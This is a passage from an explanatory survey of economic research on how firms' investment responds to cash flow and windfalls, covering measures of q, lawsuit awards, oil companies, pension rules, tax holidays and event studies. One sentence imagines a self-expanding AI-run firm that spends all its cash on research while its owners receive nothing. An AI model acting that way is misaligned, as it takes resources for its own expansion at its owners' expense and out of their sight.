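Adding cash flow to the regression improved the prediction of investment when no firms were constrained, but not when many were. Gomes argues that a constrained firm's market value already reflects its constraint, so q does too. In the version without constraints, the relationship between investment and q is nonlinear, and cash flow helps the regression approximate it.

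This result is often cited as showing that cash-flow effects don't require financial frictions. That is right if an effect means that cash flow improves predictions of investment. But the cash-flow coefficient is negative in the frictionless version and positive for real firms. It stayed negative when Gomes added noise to q with a tenth of q's variance. The same amount of noise made the coefficient positive only in the version with costly external finance. The sizes of the coefficients mean little because q and cash flow were highly correlated (0.92 in the main version), so Gomes relied on R².

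In a 2003 model by Aydoğan Alti, cash flow has a positive coefficient even without financing frictions or measurement noise. Young firms don't know how good their projects are and learn from their earnings. After a profitable year, a firm becomes more confident and invests more. Its market value also includes growth that may come many years later and has little to do with how much it should invest now, so q is a poor guide to this year's investment. The sensitivity is highest for small, young, fast-growing firms that pay low dividends. Christopher Sims raised a similar doubt when the 1988 study first appeared, and Alti showed in a fully worked-out model that this mechanism could produce the pattern.

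Moyen (2004), in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities*, used simulated firms to explain why the two sides of the 1988–2000 dispute got opposite results. She built one model in which firms could raise outside funds and another in which they couldn't. When she sorted the simulated firms by dividends, as Fazzari and colleagues had done, the low-dividend firms had the higher sensitivity. When she sorted them by model, the constrained firms had the lower sensitivity, as Kaplan and Zingales had found. So low dividends didn't reliably identify the constrained firms. A firm with access to credit can be very sensitive because, if it borrows in good years, when cash flow is also high, its investment can rise by more than its cash flow does.

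The cash-flow coefficient can even depend on the type of financing cost. Hennessy and Whited (2005) chose the costs in their model so that its firms resembled real ones. In the model, higher costs of issuing shares lowered the coefficient and higher bankruptcy costs raised it. The coefficient could therefore fall for one firm and rise for another, even though outside financing had become more expensive for both.

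### When the constraint itself distorts q

In Gomes's model, a firm's market value already reflects the cost of being short of money. Abel and Panageas (2020) show in *An Analytic Framework for Interpreting Investment Regressions* that average q can still be the wrong measure for such a firm, even when share prices contain no noise.

Their firm can never raise outside money after it starts. It makes profits in good periods and losses in bad ones, and if it runs out of cash during a bad period, it has to close for good. It therefore saves cash in good periods to survive the next bad one. Apart from finance, the firm meets Hayashi's conditions, so average and marginal q would be equal if it could borrow.

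Suppose the firm has capital of $100, cash of $20 and a market value of $150, and that each dollar of cash is worth $1.25 to the owners because it makes closure less likely. A researcher who subtracts the cash at face value gets an average q of (150 − 20)/100, or 1.30. But the cash is worth $25 to the owners, which leaves $125 for the capital, or $1.25 per unit. Buying another unit uses a dollar of cash that is also worth $1.25. Marginal q is therefore 1.25/1.25, or 1, and the firm shouldn't expand nearly as fast as its average q suggests.

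This gap changes with the firm's fortunes, and cash flow captures part of it. Abel and Panageas find a positive cash-flow coefficient, which is a sign of a constraint but doesn't mean that the firm lacks the cash for the investment it wants now. Part of the coefficient reflects future profitability. While the firm is paying dividends, an extra dollar inside it is worth exactly a dollar, average q equals marginal q, and the coefficient is zero. The firm still invests less than an unconstrained one would, because it may run short later. A sample of dividend payers with a coefficient of zero could therefore consist entirely of constrained firms.

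### Better measures of q

Some of the error in q comes from what accountants count as capital. A firm with factories that would cost 100 to replace and a market value of 300 has a q of 3. If its intangible capital, such as software, research and brands, would cost another 100 to replace, its q is only 1.5. Ryan Peters and Lucian Taylor added intangible capital to the denominator in 2017, estimating it from past research spending and part of firms' selling and administrative costs. As Abel and Panageas note, Peters and Taylor assumed that physical and intangible capital are perfect substitutes in production, which gives both kinds the same marginal q.

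Intangibles also affect the other variables in the regression. Accountants usually treat research as a running cost. If managers put an extra 50 into research that will never pay off, the usual measure of cash flow falls by 50 and capital spending stays the same. A regression on physical investment would not detect any of this waste.

Gala, Gomes and Liu (2022), in *Marginal q*, tried to estimate marginal q itself with as few assumptions as possible about technology or competition. They fitted an equation that predicts a firm's market value per unit of capital from its capital stock and its profitability, which they estimated from sales. The predicted value, which they call fitted Q, should contain less stock market noise than the raw ratio. They then used the equation to calculate how much more the firm would be worth if it had slightly more capital and the same profitability.

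Suppose a firm with capital of 100 has a fitted Q of 1.3 and is therefore worth 130. If 1% more capital lowers fitted Q by 0.4%, the larger firm is worth about 130.78. The extra unit of capital adds about 0.78 to the firm's value, so marginal q is about 0.78. The monopolist with ten plants described earlier had a similar gap between Q and marginal q.

Their data cover US manufacturers from 1973 to 2019, with 47,141 yearly observations.

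| Measure | Average | Coefficient on q | Cash-flow coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin's q | 2.87 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Fitted Q | 1.33 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Marginal q | 0.81 | 0.376 | 0.000 |

The last two cash-flow coefficients are indistinguishable from zero, and marginal q predicts investment far better than Tobin's q does. But the effect of cash flow was already only 1.5 cents of investment per dollar with Tobin's q, so a better measure could not reduce it by much.

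A more serious problem for detecting waste is that Gala and colleagues build their q partly from profitability, and profitable firms tend to have more cash. If managers invested whatever cash came in, investment would rise with profitability, and the coefficient on q could capture that increase. The cash-flow coefficient could then be zero even if investment closely followed cash flow.

Gala and colleagues report an average marginal q of 0.81, with almost three-quarters of observations below 1. Gugler and colleagues had also placed most of their firms below 1. But the estimates by Gala and colleagues may not show large-scale overinvestment, because they divide by the gross book value of plant and equipment, which doesn't deduct wear and isn't what the assets would cost today. An error that scales every firm's q by the same proportion does little harm when marginal q is used to study how investment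 responds, as it is in their paper, but it could change the result of a test of whether q is below 1.

### A coefficient that shrank

Gala and colleagues' estimate of 1.5 cents is far below the 23 to 46 cents that Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen reported for 1970–84. The samples and definitions differ, but other researchers have found a decline using the same definitions throughout. In 2012 Huafeng Chen and Shaojun Chen reported that the US coefficient had fallen over several decades and more or less disappeared, even during the credit crunch of 2007–09. Since firms clearly had trouble borrowing then, they concluded that the coefficient can't be a good measure of financing constraints.

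*Why Did the Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivity Decline over Time?* (2016) attributes the fall to a change in the economy. Newer firms have more intangible capital and face stronger competition, and their current cash flow predicts their later cash flow less well. Older firms have adapted and become more like them. For the imaginary firms, if a strong existing business still brought in more cash but no longer raised marginal q, the same error in q would produce a cash-flow coefficient of zero. The coefficient could therefore have fallen without any change in managers' behaviour or in the cost of borrowing.

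Outside money may also have become easier to get as more analysts followed firms and institutions held more of their shares. This plausibly explains the long decline, but not a low coefficient during a credit crunch.

A better measure of q might also have played a part. Andrei, Mann and Moyen found that the link between investment and q has become stronger, especially in research-intensive industries, which is surprising because those industries have the most capital missing from their accounts. They attribute the stronger link to learning about firms' prospects, and took care to separate it from any change in measurement error.

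### A sizeable effect after correcting q

The decline may also depend on how researchers measure cash flow. They usually add depreciation to accounting profit, as Gala and colleagues do. If a firm takes in 100 but writes down an old acquisition by 80, its measured cash flow is 20, although it still has the 100 to spend. Such errors push the cash-flow coefficient towards zero, and they matter more if write-downs become more common.

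In *Investment and Cash Flow*, Lewellen and Lewellen (2016) studied US firms from 1971 to 2009. They used a better measure of cash flow and also counted the previous year's cash, since firms often take time to spend what they earn. After correcting for error in q, they found that an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 32 cents of extra investment in the firms least likely to be constrained and 63 cents in those most likely to be.

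These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that error in q explains everything. For firms with good access to money, they contradict Erickson and Whited less sharply than they seem to, because 32 cents is only slightly above the range that the 2000 estimates allow for rated firms. The two studies do disagree about the firms most likely to be constrained. The Lewellens' longer sample and better measure of cash make their estimate more informative, although it also depends on whether they corrected properly for error in q.

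CFA Institute's *Investment and Cash Flow* (2017), a summary of the study, also reports what the unconstrained firms did with the rest of the money. For each extra dollar, they raised dividends by 18 cents, bought back 29 cents of shares and paid off 24 cents of debt. Shareholders and lenders therefore received about 71 cents, which we would not expect if most managers kept everything they could.

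The summary suggests that some profitable growth firms may have a free-cash-flow problem in Jensen's sense. Among unconstrained firms with the same expected cash flow, those with a lower market-to-book ratio invested more, whereas owner-run firms should invest less when the ratio is lower. Investors might be putting a lower value on firms they expect to be wasteful. But the negative relation is only weak evidence of waste, because expected cash flow and market value contain much of the same information. For that reason, Gomes's simulated firms had large coefficients with the wrong sign even though none of them wasted anything.

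### Reading a coefficient today

A positive cash-flow coefficient shows only that investment rose with earnings more than the chosen measure of q can explain. The cause could be noise in share prices, a young firm learning about its projects, a financing constraint, or managers who like to spend. We can't identify the cause from the coefficient's size, because the size also depends on how much cash flow varies and how well it predicts the future. If the effect remains after a good correction for mismeasured q, as the Lewellens' does, noise is a less likely explanation, but the others are still possible.

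A cash-flow coefficient of zero doesn't prove that a firm is well managed. If a self-expanding AI-run firm spent all its cash on research and software, the coefficient could be zero simply because the firm recorded the spending as running costs rather than investment. Its owners would notice, without measuring q, that none of the extra cash was reaching them, but they would still need to know whether the research was worth what it cost.

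## What firms do when cash arrives or disappears by chance

A good year usually gives a firm both more money and better prospects, and a regression with a poor measure of q can't separate their effects. But money from a lawsuit over a product the firm dropped years ago doesn't change the value of its projects, so a researcher can know that marginal q hasn't changed without measuring it.

Some economists have looked for cash that firms gained or lost for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Managers who serve shareholders but are short of finance would spend a windfall, and so would wasteful managers. To tell the two apart, researchers need to study firms that clearly lack good projects or look at what else managers did with the money.

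### Eleven lawsuits

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, searched the indexes of two newspapers for 1980–86 and found 110 companies that had won or lost awards in lawsuits. They dropped every case that might have changed the firm's prospects, such as those where the firm still made the disputed product (17) or the litigation restrained a competitor (8). They also dropped disputes over takeovers and royalties and cases with undisclosed terms, which left 34. In 18 of these, the award after tax and legal fees roughly equalled or exceeded the firm's average yearly operating income. Two of the 18 firms lacked the necessary filings and five had lost their cases, which left 11.

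The median award was $8.9 million, and the median ratio of award to assets was 22%. The oil company Pennzoil won by far the largest award, $2.3 billion from its rival Texaco.

Most of these firms were barely profitable. Their median q, measured with book values, was 0.52, which was probably too high because share prices already included part of the expected award. If prices had included the full award, the median q without it would be 0.35, and no firm's q would be above 0.6. Average q can mislead, but the median firm's low investment, only 6% of its assets a year, is consistent with it. A lack of money for good projects therefore probably doesn't explain most of what the firms did next.

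Blanchard and colleagues worked out what such firms should do under three theories. In the first, firms can raise money freely at a fair price. In the second, managers are loyal, but investors know too little about the firm to fund it properly. In the third, which follows Jensen, managers want the firm to survive and stay independent under their control.

| Decision | Money freely available | Loyal managers, wary investors | Managers who want to stay in charge | What happened |
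|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in existing business | No change | No change | No change or small rise | Median yearly rise of 6% of the award |
| Moves into new lines of business | No change | No change or small rise | Rise | Five firms bought into new lines |
| Closing or selling old lines | No change | Rise | Rise | Ten firms discontinued assets, up from four |
| Dividends and open-market buybacks | Rise | Rise | No change | Median dividend unchanged; most buybacks from large holders |
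| Executive pay | No change | No change | Rise | Median rise of 16% of the award for the top executives |
| Long-term debt | No change or fall | No change or fall | Could go either way | Median rise of 15% of the award |

The closures don't distinguish the second theory from the third, because closing a business is expensive. UNC Resources spent over half of its award cleaning up its uranium and mining sites, which it might not have been able to afford otherwise.

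The acquisitions are harder to explain as the choices of managers loyal to shareholders. Over about four years, the median firm spent as much on acquisitions as it had won in court. The firms in the worst trouble bought businesses only in industries new to them. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business, and UNC moved into pilot training and turbine repairs. DASA got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years, and Pennzoil closed the larger of its two new lines after two years, at a large cost.

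Most firms also borrowed more, though they had just received cash and had few good uses for it. The buybacks went mainly to large outside shareholders, who were best placed to challenge the managers. Berkey Photo paid more than the market price to buy out its largest shareholder, which had been planning to raise its stake from 16% to 45%. At Howell, buybacks from the founder's relatives and others helped raise the chief executive's stake from 30% to 53%. Howell was one of only two firms that paid a large part of the award as dividends, and in both, managers and their families owned much of the stock.

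One firm, Jamesbury, seems to fit the second theory better. It began building a plant for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award when the news came out. Investors may have thought it had a good project but had lacked the money for it.

### How much eleven firms can show

Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers were trying to keep their firms alive and independent, with themselves in charge. This differs a little from wanting growth, since the same managers were closing large parts of their old businesses. The three firms that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues inferred that a firm holding cash attracts buyers who will waste it themselves. Even managers who would rather serve the owners may therefore spend the money first. But three mergers are a small sample, and a merger may have been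 the best outcome for the owners of a failing firm.

The evidence on value is less clear than the evidence on behaviour. In the ten days around the announcement, the median firm's market value rose by only about 30% of the award. Investors may have expected waste, but they may also have known for years that the money was coming, and Blanchard and colleagues accepted that they couldn't tell which from share prices. They also compared each firm's value three years later with what it would have been worth had it put its investment money into an account of similar risk paying 10% a year. The median firm was $31 million worse off in one version of this calculation and $20 million worse off in another, but almost broke even in a third. The first version puts UNC's loss at $338 million, although UNC had invested only $216 million, so the figure probably includes the decline of its old business.

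The payments to executives, the new debt and the selective buybacks are the stronger evidence, and they don't depend on these calculations. But they come from 11 troubled firms in the 1980s. A manager whose main product is dying has an unusually strong reason to look for another business. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small for definite conclusions.

*The Marginal Value of Cash* (Dasgupta, Li and Li, 2022) addresses the same question for a much broader range of firms: how much is one more dollar of cash in a firm worth to its owners? If the firm is raising outside money at an extra cost of about 4 cents per dollar, another dollar of its own saves at most $1.04. If it is paying money out, a manager acting in the owners' interest would keep another dollar only if it were worth at least a dollar inside the firm. Waste lowers both figures. The paper fitted a model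 in which managers can divert some of the cash to themselves to company data. It estimated the value of the extra dollar at $1.018 before the losses from managers' self-interest and $1.005 after them.

On this estimate, misuse costs owners a little over 1 cent per dollar, whereas the lawsuit study would imply a loss of 70 cents if we ignored the awards that investors had expected. Both figures can be right, because an average firm may handle cash well while a failing one doesn't. The model is also poorly suited to finding badly run firms, because its main version gives all firms the same financing costs and the same scope for diverting cash. They differ only in how lucky they have been with their productivity. A few managers who waste most of a windfall would barely change the average.

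Dasgupta and colleagues also explain why many earlier estimates of the value of a dollar of cash range so widely, from 45 cents to $1.77. They argue that the usual method measures the value of a dollar of cash flow rather than the cash itself. A dollar earned this year often means more will follow, so investors may value it at well over a dollar even if the cash itself is worth exactly one.

### Oil money and other divisions

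Lawsuit awards of this size are rare, but a fall in the price of oil takes cash from many companies at once. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont 1997) used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to study oil companies that also owned businesses in other industries. Cheaper oil left the parent company with less money but shouldn't have made projects in an unrelated division any worse. If the division could raise the money it needed based on the quality of its own projects, its investment wouldn't have changed.

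The 26 companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses by significantly more than was typical in those industries. The cuts fell mainly on divisions that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. If those divisions had good projects, the companies invested too little in 1986. But if the companies had been using spare oil money to prop up weak businesses, they had invested too much in 1985, and the fall in oil prices corrected it. Lamont described the companies as awash in cash in 1985 and their non-oil businesses as underperforming, which suggests overinvestment and fits Jensen's view of the industry.

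Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, doubted that cash had anything to do with the investment cuts. Suppose a company wants to invest 80 a year and has cash flow of 100 in 1985 and 60 in 1986. It invests 80 and then 60, so investment falls by 20 while cash flow falls by 40. Whenever a company first runs short in the second year, investment should fall by less than cash flow.

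Only 12 of the 26 companies fitted this pattern. Cash flow rose at six others, including DuPont and Mobil, but all six cut investment. Another seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen, and one invested more despite having less cash. Together, the 26 companies ended 1986 with $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over 25% more than a year before, and more than half bought back shares that year. Schnure found only two, Fina and Zapata, that seemed short of money, and both had probably been short in 1985 as well.

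These figures are strong evidence against underinvestment. They also count somewhat against waste, because managers who spend whatever they have shouldn't cut back when cash flow rises. Schnure added that only 5 of the 39 non-oil divisions had invested more than their pretax income in 1985, compared with 69% of firms in the same industries, so by this rough standard the divisions' spending hadn't been lavish. But company-wide totals include oil wells that were no longer worth drilling, and they don't explain why chemical plants and other unrelated businesses lost more investment than their competitors did. Lamont's result therefore seems better at showing that a division's budget depends on its parent's fortunes than at showing whether the budget was too large or too small.

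### Compulsory pension payments

Rauh (2006), in *Investment and Financing Constraints*, studied losses of cash in a much larger sample. US firms that promise workers a fixed pension must set aside money for it, and the law requires them to add more if the fund falls short. A firm with a large pension deficit may well be doing badly in other ways, so Rauh couldn't simply compare firms with and without deficits. But the required payment jumps or changes slope at certain deficit sizes, while a firm's prospects presumably change smoothly.

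Suppose two firms each owe pensions worth 100 and their workers earn another 5 of pension rights this year. One has 101 in its fund and doesn't have to pay anything. The other has 99, so under the rules of the time it must pay for the new rights plus a tenth of the shortfall, for a total of 5.1. The two funds are almost equally healthy, but one firm has 5.1 less to spend. Rauh used such features of the rules to separate the effect of the payment from that of the deficit.

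Rauh's data covered 1,522 firms in the 1990s. Franzoni reports in *Underinvestment vs. overinvestment* that investment fell by 60 to 70 cents for each dollar of compulsory payments. The effect was especially clear in firms likely to have trouble borrowing, such as those with weak credit ratings. The link with credit ratings suggests too little investment. But Franzoni points out that empire builders would also cut back if they lost cash, so the link doesn't rule out waste in other firms.

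The result may also depend on a few unusual firms. Bakke and Whited (2012), in *Threshold Events and Identification*, traced it to a small group with heavily underfunded pensions. In Franzoni's data, the firms with the largest required payments had lower sales growth, lower profit margins and higher debt than the rest. In *What Can Cash Shortfalls and Windfalls Tell Us About Finance Constraints?*, Whited used a model of firms facing such payments and found that they take care to avoid costly shortfalls and suffer them only after serious falls in profit. If so, a compulsory payment is partly a sign of earlier bad luck, and some of the lost investment may reflect worse prospects rather than the lost cash.

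A 2012 US law reduced the payments, providing the same experiment in reverse. *Stakeholder conflicts and cash flow shocks* found no average increase in investment, although the law's supporters had expected firms to invest the savings. Firms instead held the money in liquid assets or paid it out to shareholders.

The two pension results are compatible if most firms have about as much money as they need. A firm might have 100 in cash, good projects that need 90 and no affordable outside finance. If it loses 30, it has to cut investment to 70, but if it gains 30, it still has good uses for only 90. A manager who spent everything would invest 70 in the first case and 130 in the second. The lack of extra investment after 2012 therefore counts against the idea that firms generally waste spare cash, although the results may also differ because they come from different firms and decades.

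### Foreign profits that came home

Until 2018, the US taxed its companies' foreign profits when they brought the money home. A company that earned $100 abroad and paid $20 of foreign tax owed another $15 when it brought the profit back. Many companies left the money abroad. A 2004 law cut the extra tax in this example to $2.25 for one year, and the amount companies brought home rose from an average of $62 billion a year to $299 billion in 2005. Congress wanted companies to spend the money on jobs and investment at home, and the rules forbade using it for dividends, share buybacks or executive pay.

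Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, used confidential government data to trace where the money went. Managers chose how much to bring home, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of the money with the plans that made managers want it. To avoid this, the researchers predicted which firms would gain most from the holiday using features the firms already had in 2004, such as low foreign tax bills or subsidiaries in tax havens. Firms with both advantages increased the average amount they brought home from $23 million to $122 million, while other firms increased theirs from $17 million to $32 million.

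Each extra dollar brought home led to less than 1 cent of extra investment in the US. The margin of error extends to 25 cents, which is still too little for the boom Congress had hoped for. Jobs, research, debt and chief executives' pay didn't change noticeably either. Payouts to shareholders rose by between 60 and 92 cents, mostly through buybacks. Firms could technically comply with the rules by using the foreign money for investments they had already planned and paying out the domestic money set aside for those investments.

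This is the best evidence in the section against a general habit of empire building. Managers had a large sum and a government urging them to spend it, but on average they paid most of it to shareholders. Michael Faulkender and Mitchell Petersen, however, found extra domestic investment among firms that seemed short of finance. Dharmapala and colleagues replied that the data in that study left out more than half of US multinationals, and they found no such effect using six measures of financial constraint. Many of the same companies were also sending new money to their foreign subsidiaries while bringing old profits home, which they could hardly have done if they had been short of cash.

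However, payouts rose only in firms whose shareholders had reasonable power over managers. In roughly the quarter of firms with the most legal defences against takeovers, the extra payout was about zero. The estimated rise in their domestic investment, 29 cents per dollar, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the study couldn't establish where their money went. Empire-building managers could also have spent the profits abroad before 2004, leaving their firms less to bring home.

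A 2017 tax reform freed at least another $1.7 trillion of foreign profits. In *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity*, Albertus, Glover and Levine found that firms paid out only about 30 cents of each freed dollar over the next two years and kept about 48 cents without investing it. They found no rise in investment or acquisitions, and no difference in behavior at firms with stronger institutional shareholders. Firms may have kept the cash as a precaution, or owners may have cared too little about it to press for it. Keeping half of a windfall for two years is therefore not unusual, so it is hard to identify early a firm that will never pay it out.

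### Why the answers differ

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they cover different firms. The lawsuit winners were mostly small, in decline and partly owned by their managers, and a typical award was large enough to change the whole company. Among firms that had to make pension payments, the average payment was only about 0.7% of the firm's market value, and the largest payers were weaker than other firms, though not usually close to failure. The multinationals in the tax studies were richer than other listed companies and could borrow more easily. We expect losing cash to hurt investment most at the weaker pension sponsors, and extra cash to reach shareholders most easily at large companies with powerful investors.

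The effect of a windfall may also depend on country or ownership. *Cash windfalls and acquisitions* (von Beschwitz, 2018) studied a German reform that let companies sell their shares in other firms tax-free. Companies that could raise cash this way became 14% more likely to buy another company, and the extra purchases destroyed value, especially when the windfall was large. The study didn't select companies for being in trouble, so the pattern in the lawsuit study isn't confined to failing firms.

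In both studies the waste took the form of acquisitions. The lawsuit winners barely raised their ordinary capital spending, so a study of capital spending alone, like the usual investment regressions, would have found almost no waste. Missed acquisitions can't explain the better results for American multinationals, because Albertus and colleagues looked at acquisitions directly, and Dharmapala and colleagues used a measure of total plant and equipment that includes what a firm gains by buying other firms.

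## How share prices respond to spending and retained cash

Studies of windfalls show what managers do with extra money, but often leave it unclear whether the owners lost money as a result. Share prices provide more direct evidence, since investors have their own money at stake when they judge a firm's plans. If a firm's value falls when it announces more spending, investors apparently think the new projects are worth less than they cost.

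### Measuring the reaction

Economists measure such reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected anyway. Lie, in *Excess Funds and Agency Problems*, used the standard version, which begins by fitting this equation to 250 trading days before the announcement:

share's return = α + β × market's return + error

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return this equation predicts. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2, and on the day of the announcement the market rises by 0.5% and the share by 2.1%. The predicted return is 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%, so the abnormal return is 1.5%. For a single firm that could easily be chance, so researchers average over many announcements.

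The abnormal return depends on marginal q. The firm in the opening example had 100 in cash and an existing plant worth 1,250 to investors. If investors expect it to build only the good production line and pay out the remaining cash, they will value the firm at 1,370. If the managers then announce that they will also build the second plant, which costs 60 and is worth 37.5, the firm's value should fall by 22.5, or 1.6%. In general, the change in value is the unexpected spending multiplied by (marginal q − 1).

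An event study can detect wasteful spending only if the spending surprises investors. Investors who knew these managers well would have expected the second plant and already valued the firm at 1,347.5, so the announcement wouldn't move the price. Cancelling the plant would raise the price by 1.7%. An event study can therefore miss the most habitual waste.

### Capital budgets

McConnell and Muscarella (1985), in *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm*, applied the method to 658 announcements of company-wide spending plans from 1975 to 1981. They assumed that investors expected each firm to spend as much as in the previous year, or as much as it had last announced, and counted any other figure as a surprise. They compared the share's two-day return around the announcement with its usual two-day return in the surrounding months.

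If managers serve the owners, a larger budget should mean the firm has found more good projects, and its shares should rise, whereas investors should welcome cuts if managers only want a bigger firm. McConnell and Muscarella also included public utilities, whose prices regulators are supposed to set so that new investment earns just the cost of capital. Marginal q is then 1, so a change in spending shouldn't affect the share price.

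| Announcement | Number | Two-day return | Usual two-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial firms, larger budget | 427 | +1.21% | +0.19% |
| Industrial firms, smaller budget | 120 | −1.52% | +0.16% |
| Utilities, larger budget | 83 | −0.09% | +0.15% |
| Utilities, smaller budget | 28 | −0.13% | +0.16% |
| Mostly exploration, larger budget | 84 | −0.55% | +0.28% |
| Mostly exploration, smaller budget | 9 | +1.49% | +0.27% |

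The last two rows cover a subset of the industrial firms, those that budgeted more than half of their spending for exploration and development, mainly of oil and gas fields. Investors disliked extra spending by these firms and seemed to welcome cuts, but the result for cuts rests on only nine cases and could easily be chance.

On average, the industrial firms don't look like empire builders. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen acknowledged that this result is inconsistent with his theory, and suggested that firms announcing changes in their budgets tend not to have free cash flow. He may be right, but he had no direct evidence. Share-price responses also varied a lot, and shares failed to rise after 38% of the budget increases.

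A larger budget may also signal that the firm's existing business is doing well. Investors would then bid up the shares because of the higher earnings, whatever they thought of the new projects. McConnell and Muscarella couldn't rule this out, but they thought utilities' budgets should carry the same news, and utilities' shares didn't react. However, a regulator who holds a utility's return near the cost of capital also limits how much good news about earnings there can be, which weakens their argument. The industrial results hardly changed when McConnell and Muscarella dropped announcements that came with other company news, such as earnings or dividends, but that doesn't remove news about earnings that the budget itself reveals.

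The exploration result has other explanations. Colleagues suggested to McConnell and Muscarella that a larger exploration budget might mean that drilling had become more expensive, or that the company had less oil than investors thought. McConnell and Muscarella were wary of a pattern that emerged only after they had divided the data in many ways. When exploration took up less than half of a larger budget that also included plant and equipment, shares rose by 2.27%. To decide whether oil companies were wasting money, we need to know what their exploration earned.

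### An industry that needed to shrink

The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the end of the decade. Americans used less oil as a result, and people stopped expecting the price to keep climbing. Real interest rates rose, which made it more expensive to hold oil in the ground, and the cost of finding more oil also rose. Jensen concluded that by the late 1970s the industry had too many refineries, too large a distribution network and too much oil in reserve.

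The companies were also making enormous profits because the oil they already owned had become more valuable. In 1984 the ten largest had a combined cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. Like the monopolist with ten plants, they had a very profitable existing business but poor prospects for adding to it. Firms in a shrinking industry usually run short of money and have to cut back, but the oil companies could keep drilling without raising money from investors.

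Bernard Picchi, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, compared the value of the oil that 30 large oil companies added from 1982 to 1984 with what they had spent to add it. Depending on the year and the method, the companies got back from less than 60 cents to slightly more than 90 cents for each dollar, which is roughly a marginal q of 0.6 to 0.9 for the whole exploration programme. Picchi recommended that 23 of the companies immediately cut exploration and production spending by about 25–30%.

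Picchi's figures support the explanation that investors marked the shares down because exploration was unprofitable. But they cover slightly later years than the share price study, and they depend on the price of oil. Picchi thought the returns were inadequate even at $30 a barrel, and the price had already fallen to $26 or $27. If it had doubled instead, much of the same drilling would have looked like a good investment.

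People said at the time that it was cheaper to buy oil on Wall Street than to drill for it. Jensen argued that investors were valuing the oil correctly but subtracting the money they expected managers to waste. Suppose a company owns 100 million barrels in the ground, worth $10 each, or $1,000 million. Investors expect it to spend $100 million every year on exploration that finds only 7.5 million barrels, worth $75 million. At a 10% cost of capital, losing $25 million a year forever reduces the company's value by $250 million. Its shares are therefore worth $750 million, or $7.50 for each barrel it owns, while finding another barrel costs $13.33.

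If replacement cost is the cost of finding oil, this company has a q of 0.56, so the first test would detect a problem. Only part of the gap between q and 1 comes from expected waste. Even if exploration stopped, q would be only 0.75, because finding oil costs more than the oil is worth. A buyer who pays $900 million for the company and stops the exploration makes $100 million, and the old shareholders gain $150 million.

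Oil companies also spent cash outside the industry. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought the manufacturer Reliance Electric and the office-equipment maker Vydec, and Sohio, Arco and Amoco bought mining companies. Jensen ranked these purchases among the least successful of the decade. He blamed inexperience as well as bad luck, since the minerals industry collapsed soon afterwards. He also thought the purchases might have been better than more drilling, because the money at least went to the shareholders of the acquired companies.

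Managers may have kept exploring for reasons other than empire building. Exploration had worked well for decades, and record profits made it hard to see that the next well was a bad investment. Politicians and the public, who believed that the country had too little oil, also pressed the companies to spend their profits on finding more.

### What takeovers changed

Takeovers forced the issue. T. Boone Pickens of Mesa Petroleum began bidding for larger oil companies, and the industry started to merge, borrow and return money to shareholders. By Jensen's count, shareholders gained over $17 billion from three mergers alone (Gulf with Chevron, Getty with Texaco, and Conoco with DuPont). Other companies changed their plans without being taken over:

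| Company | Main changes | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips, under threat of takeover | Bought back 53% of its shares for $4.5 billion in debt, raised its dividend by 25%, cut capital spending | +20% |
| Unocal, under threat of takeover | Bought back 52% of its shares with $4.2 billion in debt, planned lower capital spending | +35% |
| ARCO, voluntarily | Bought back 25% of its shares for $4 billion, raised its dividend by 33%, cut exploration by 35–40% | +30% |
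| Diamond-Shamrock, voluntarily | Bought back 6% of its shares, cut its dividend by 43%, raised exploration by $100 million a year | −2% |

Diamond-Shamrock is a useful comparison because it also announced a reorganization, but one that increased spending on exploration and reduced payments to shareholders. Still, Jensen chose these four companies to illustrate the theory, and each changed several things at once. New debt lowered their taxes, ARCO cut its workforce by 13%, and a lower dividend can be a sign of trouble. Critics of takeovers argued that shareholders' gains from them generally came partly from lower taxes and from breaking agreements with employees. Jensen disputed this, but a rise in the share price can't settle the dispute because it measures only what shareholders gained.

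The oil case is still strong evidence of overinvestment, because the evidence of poor returns on drilling doesn't depend on share prices, and the price reactions support the same conclusion. It also suggests that owners could get their money out mainly because someone could buy the company.

### Payouts and the rival explanation

Investors also react when companies pay out or raise money. Jensen collected 32 average share-price reactions from earlier event studies and found that all but three fit his theory. Shares rose 3.7% when a firm started paying dividends and fell 3.6% when it cut them. They rose 14% when a firm offered its shareholders debt in exchange for their shares, and fell 3% when an industrial firm sold new shares.

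Signalling, a theory that involves no waste, could also explain most of these reactions. Managers know more about their firm than investors do, so a higher dividend may be a sign that they expect the earnings to pay for it. Issuing new shares can be a bad sign, since undervalued firms avoid selling them. Jensen himself thought his results looked too good, because his theory applies only to firms with free cash flow and most of the studies had mixed them with firms that had none.

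In 1989, Larry Lang and Robert Litzenberger tried to separate the overinvestment and signalling explanations of how share prices react to dividends. They treated a q below 1 as a sign of overinvestment. Since average q tends to overstate marginal q, a firm with an average q below 1 probably has a marginal q below 1 too. A dividend increase at such a firm takes money away from bad projects and should raise its value. The effect should be smaller at a firm with a high q, where there is less waste to prevent. If dividends are instead signals, there is no obvious reason for the price reaction to depend on q.

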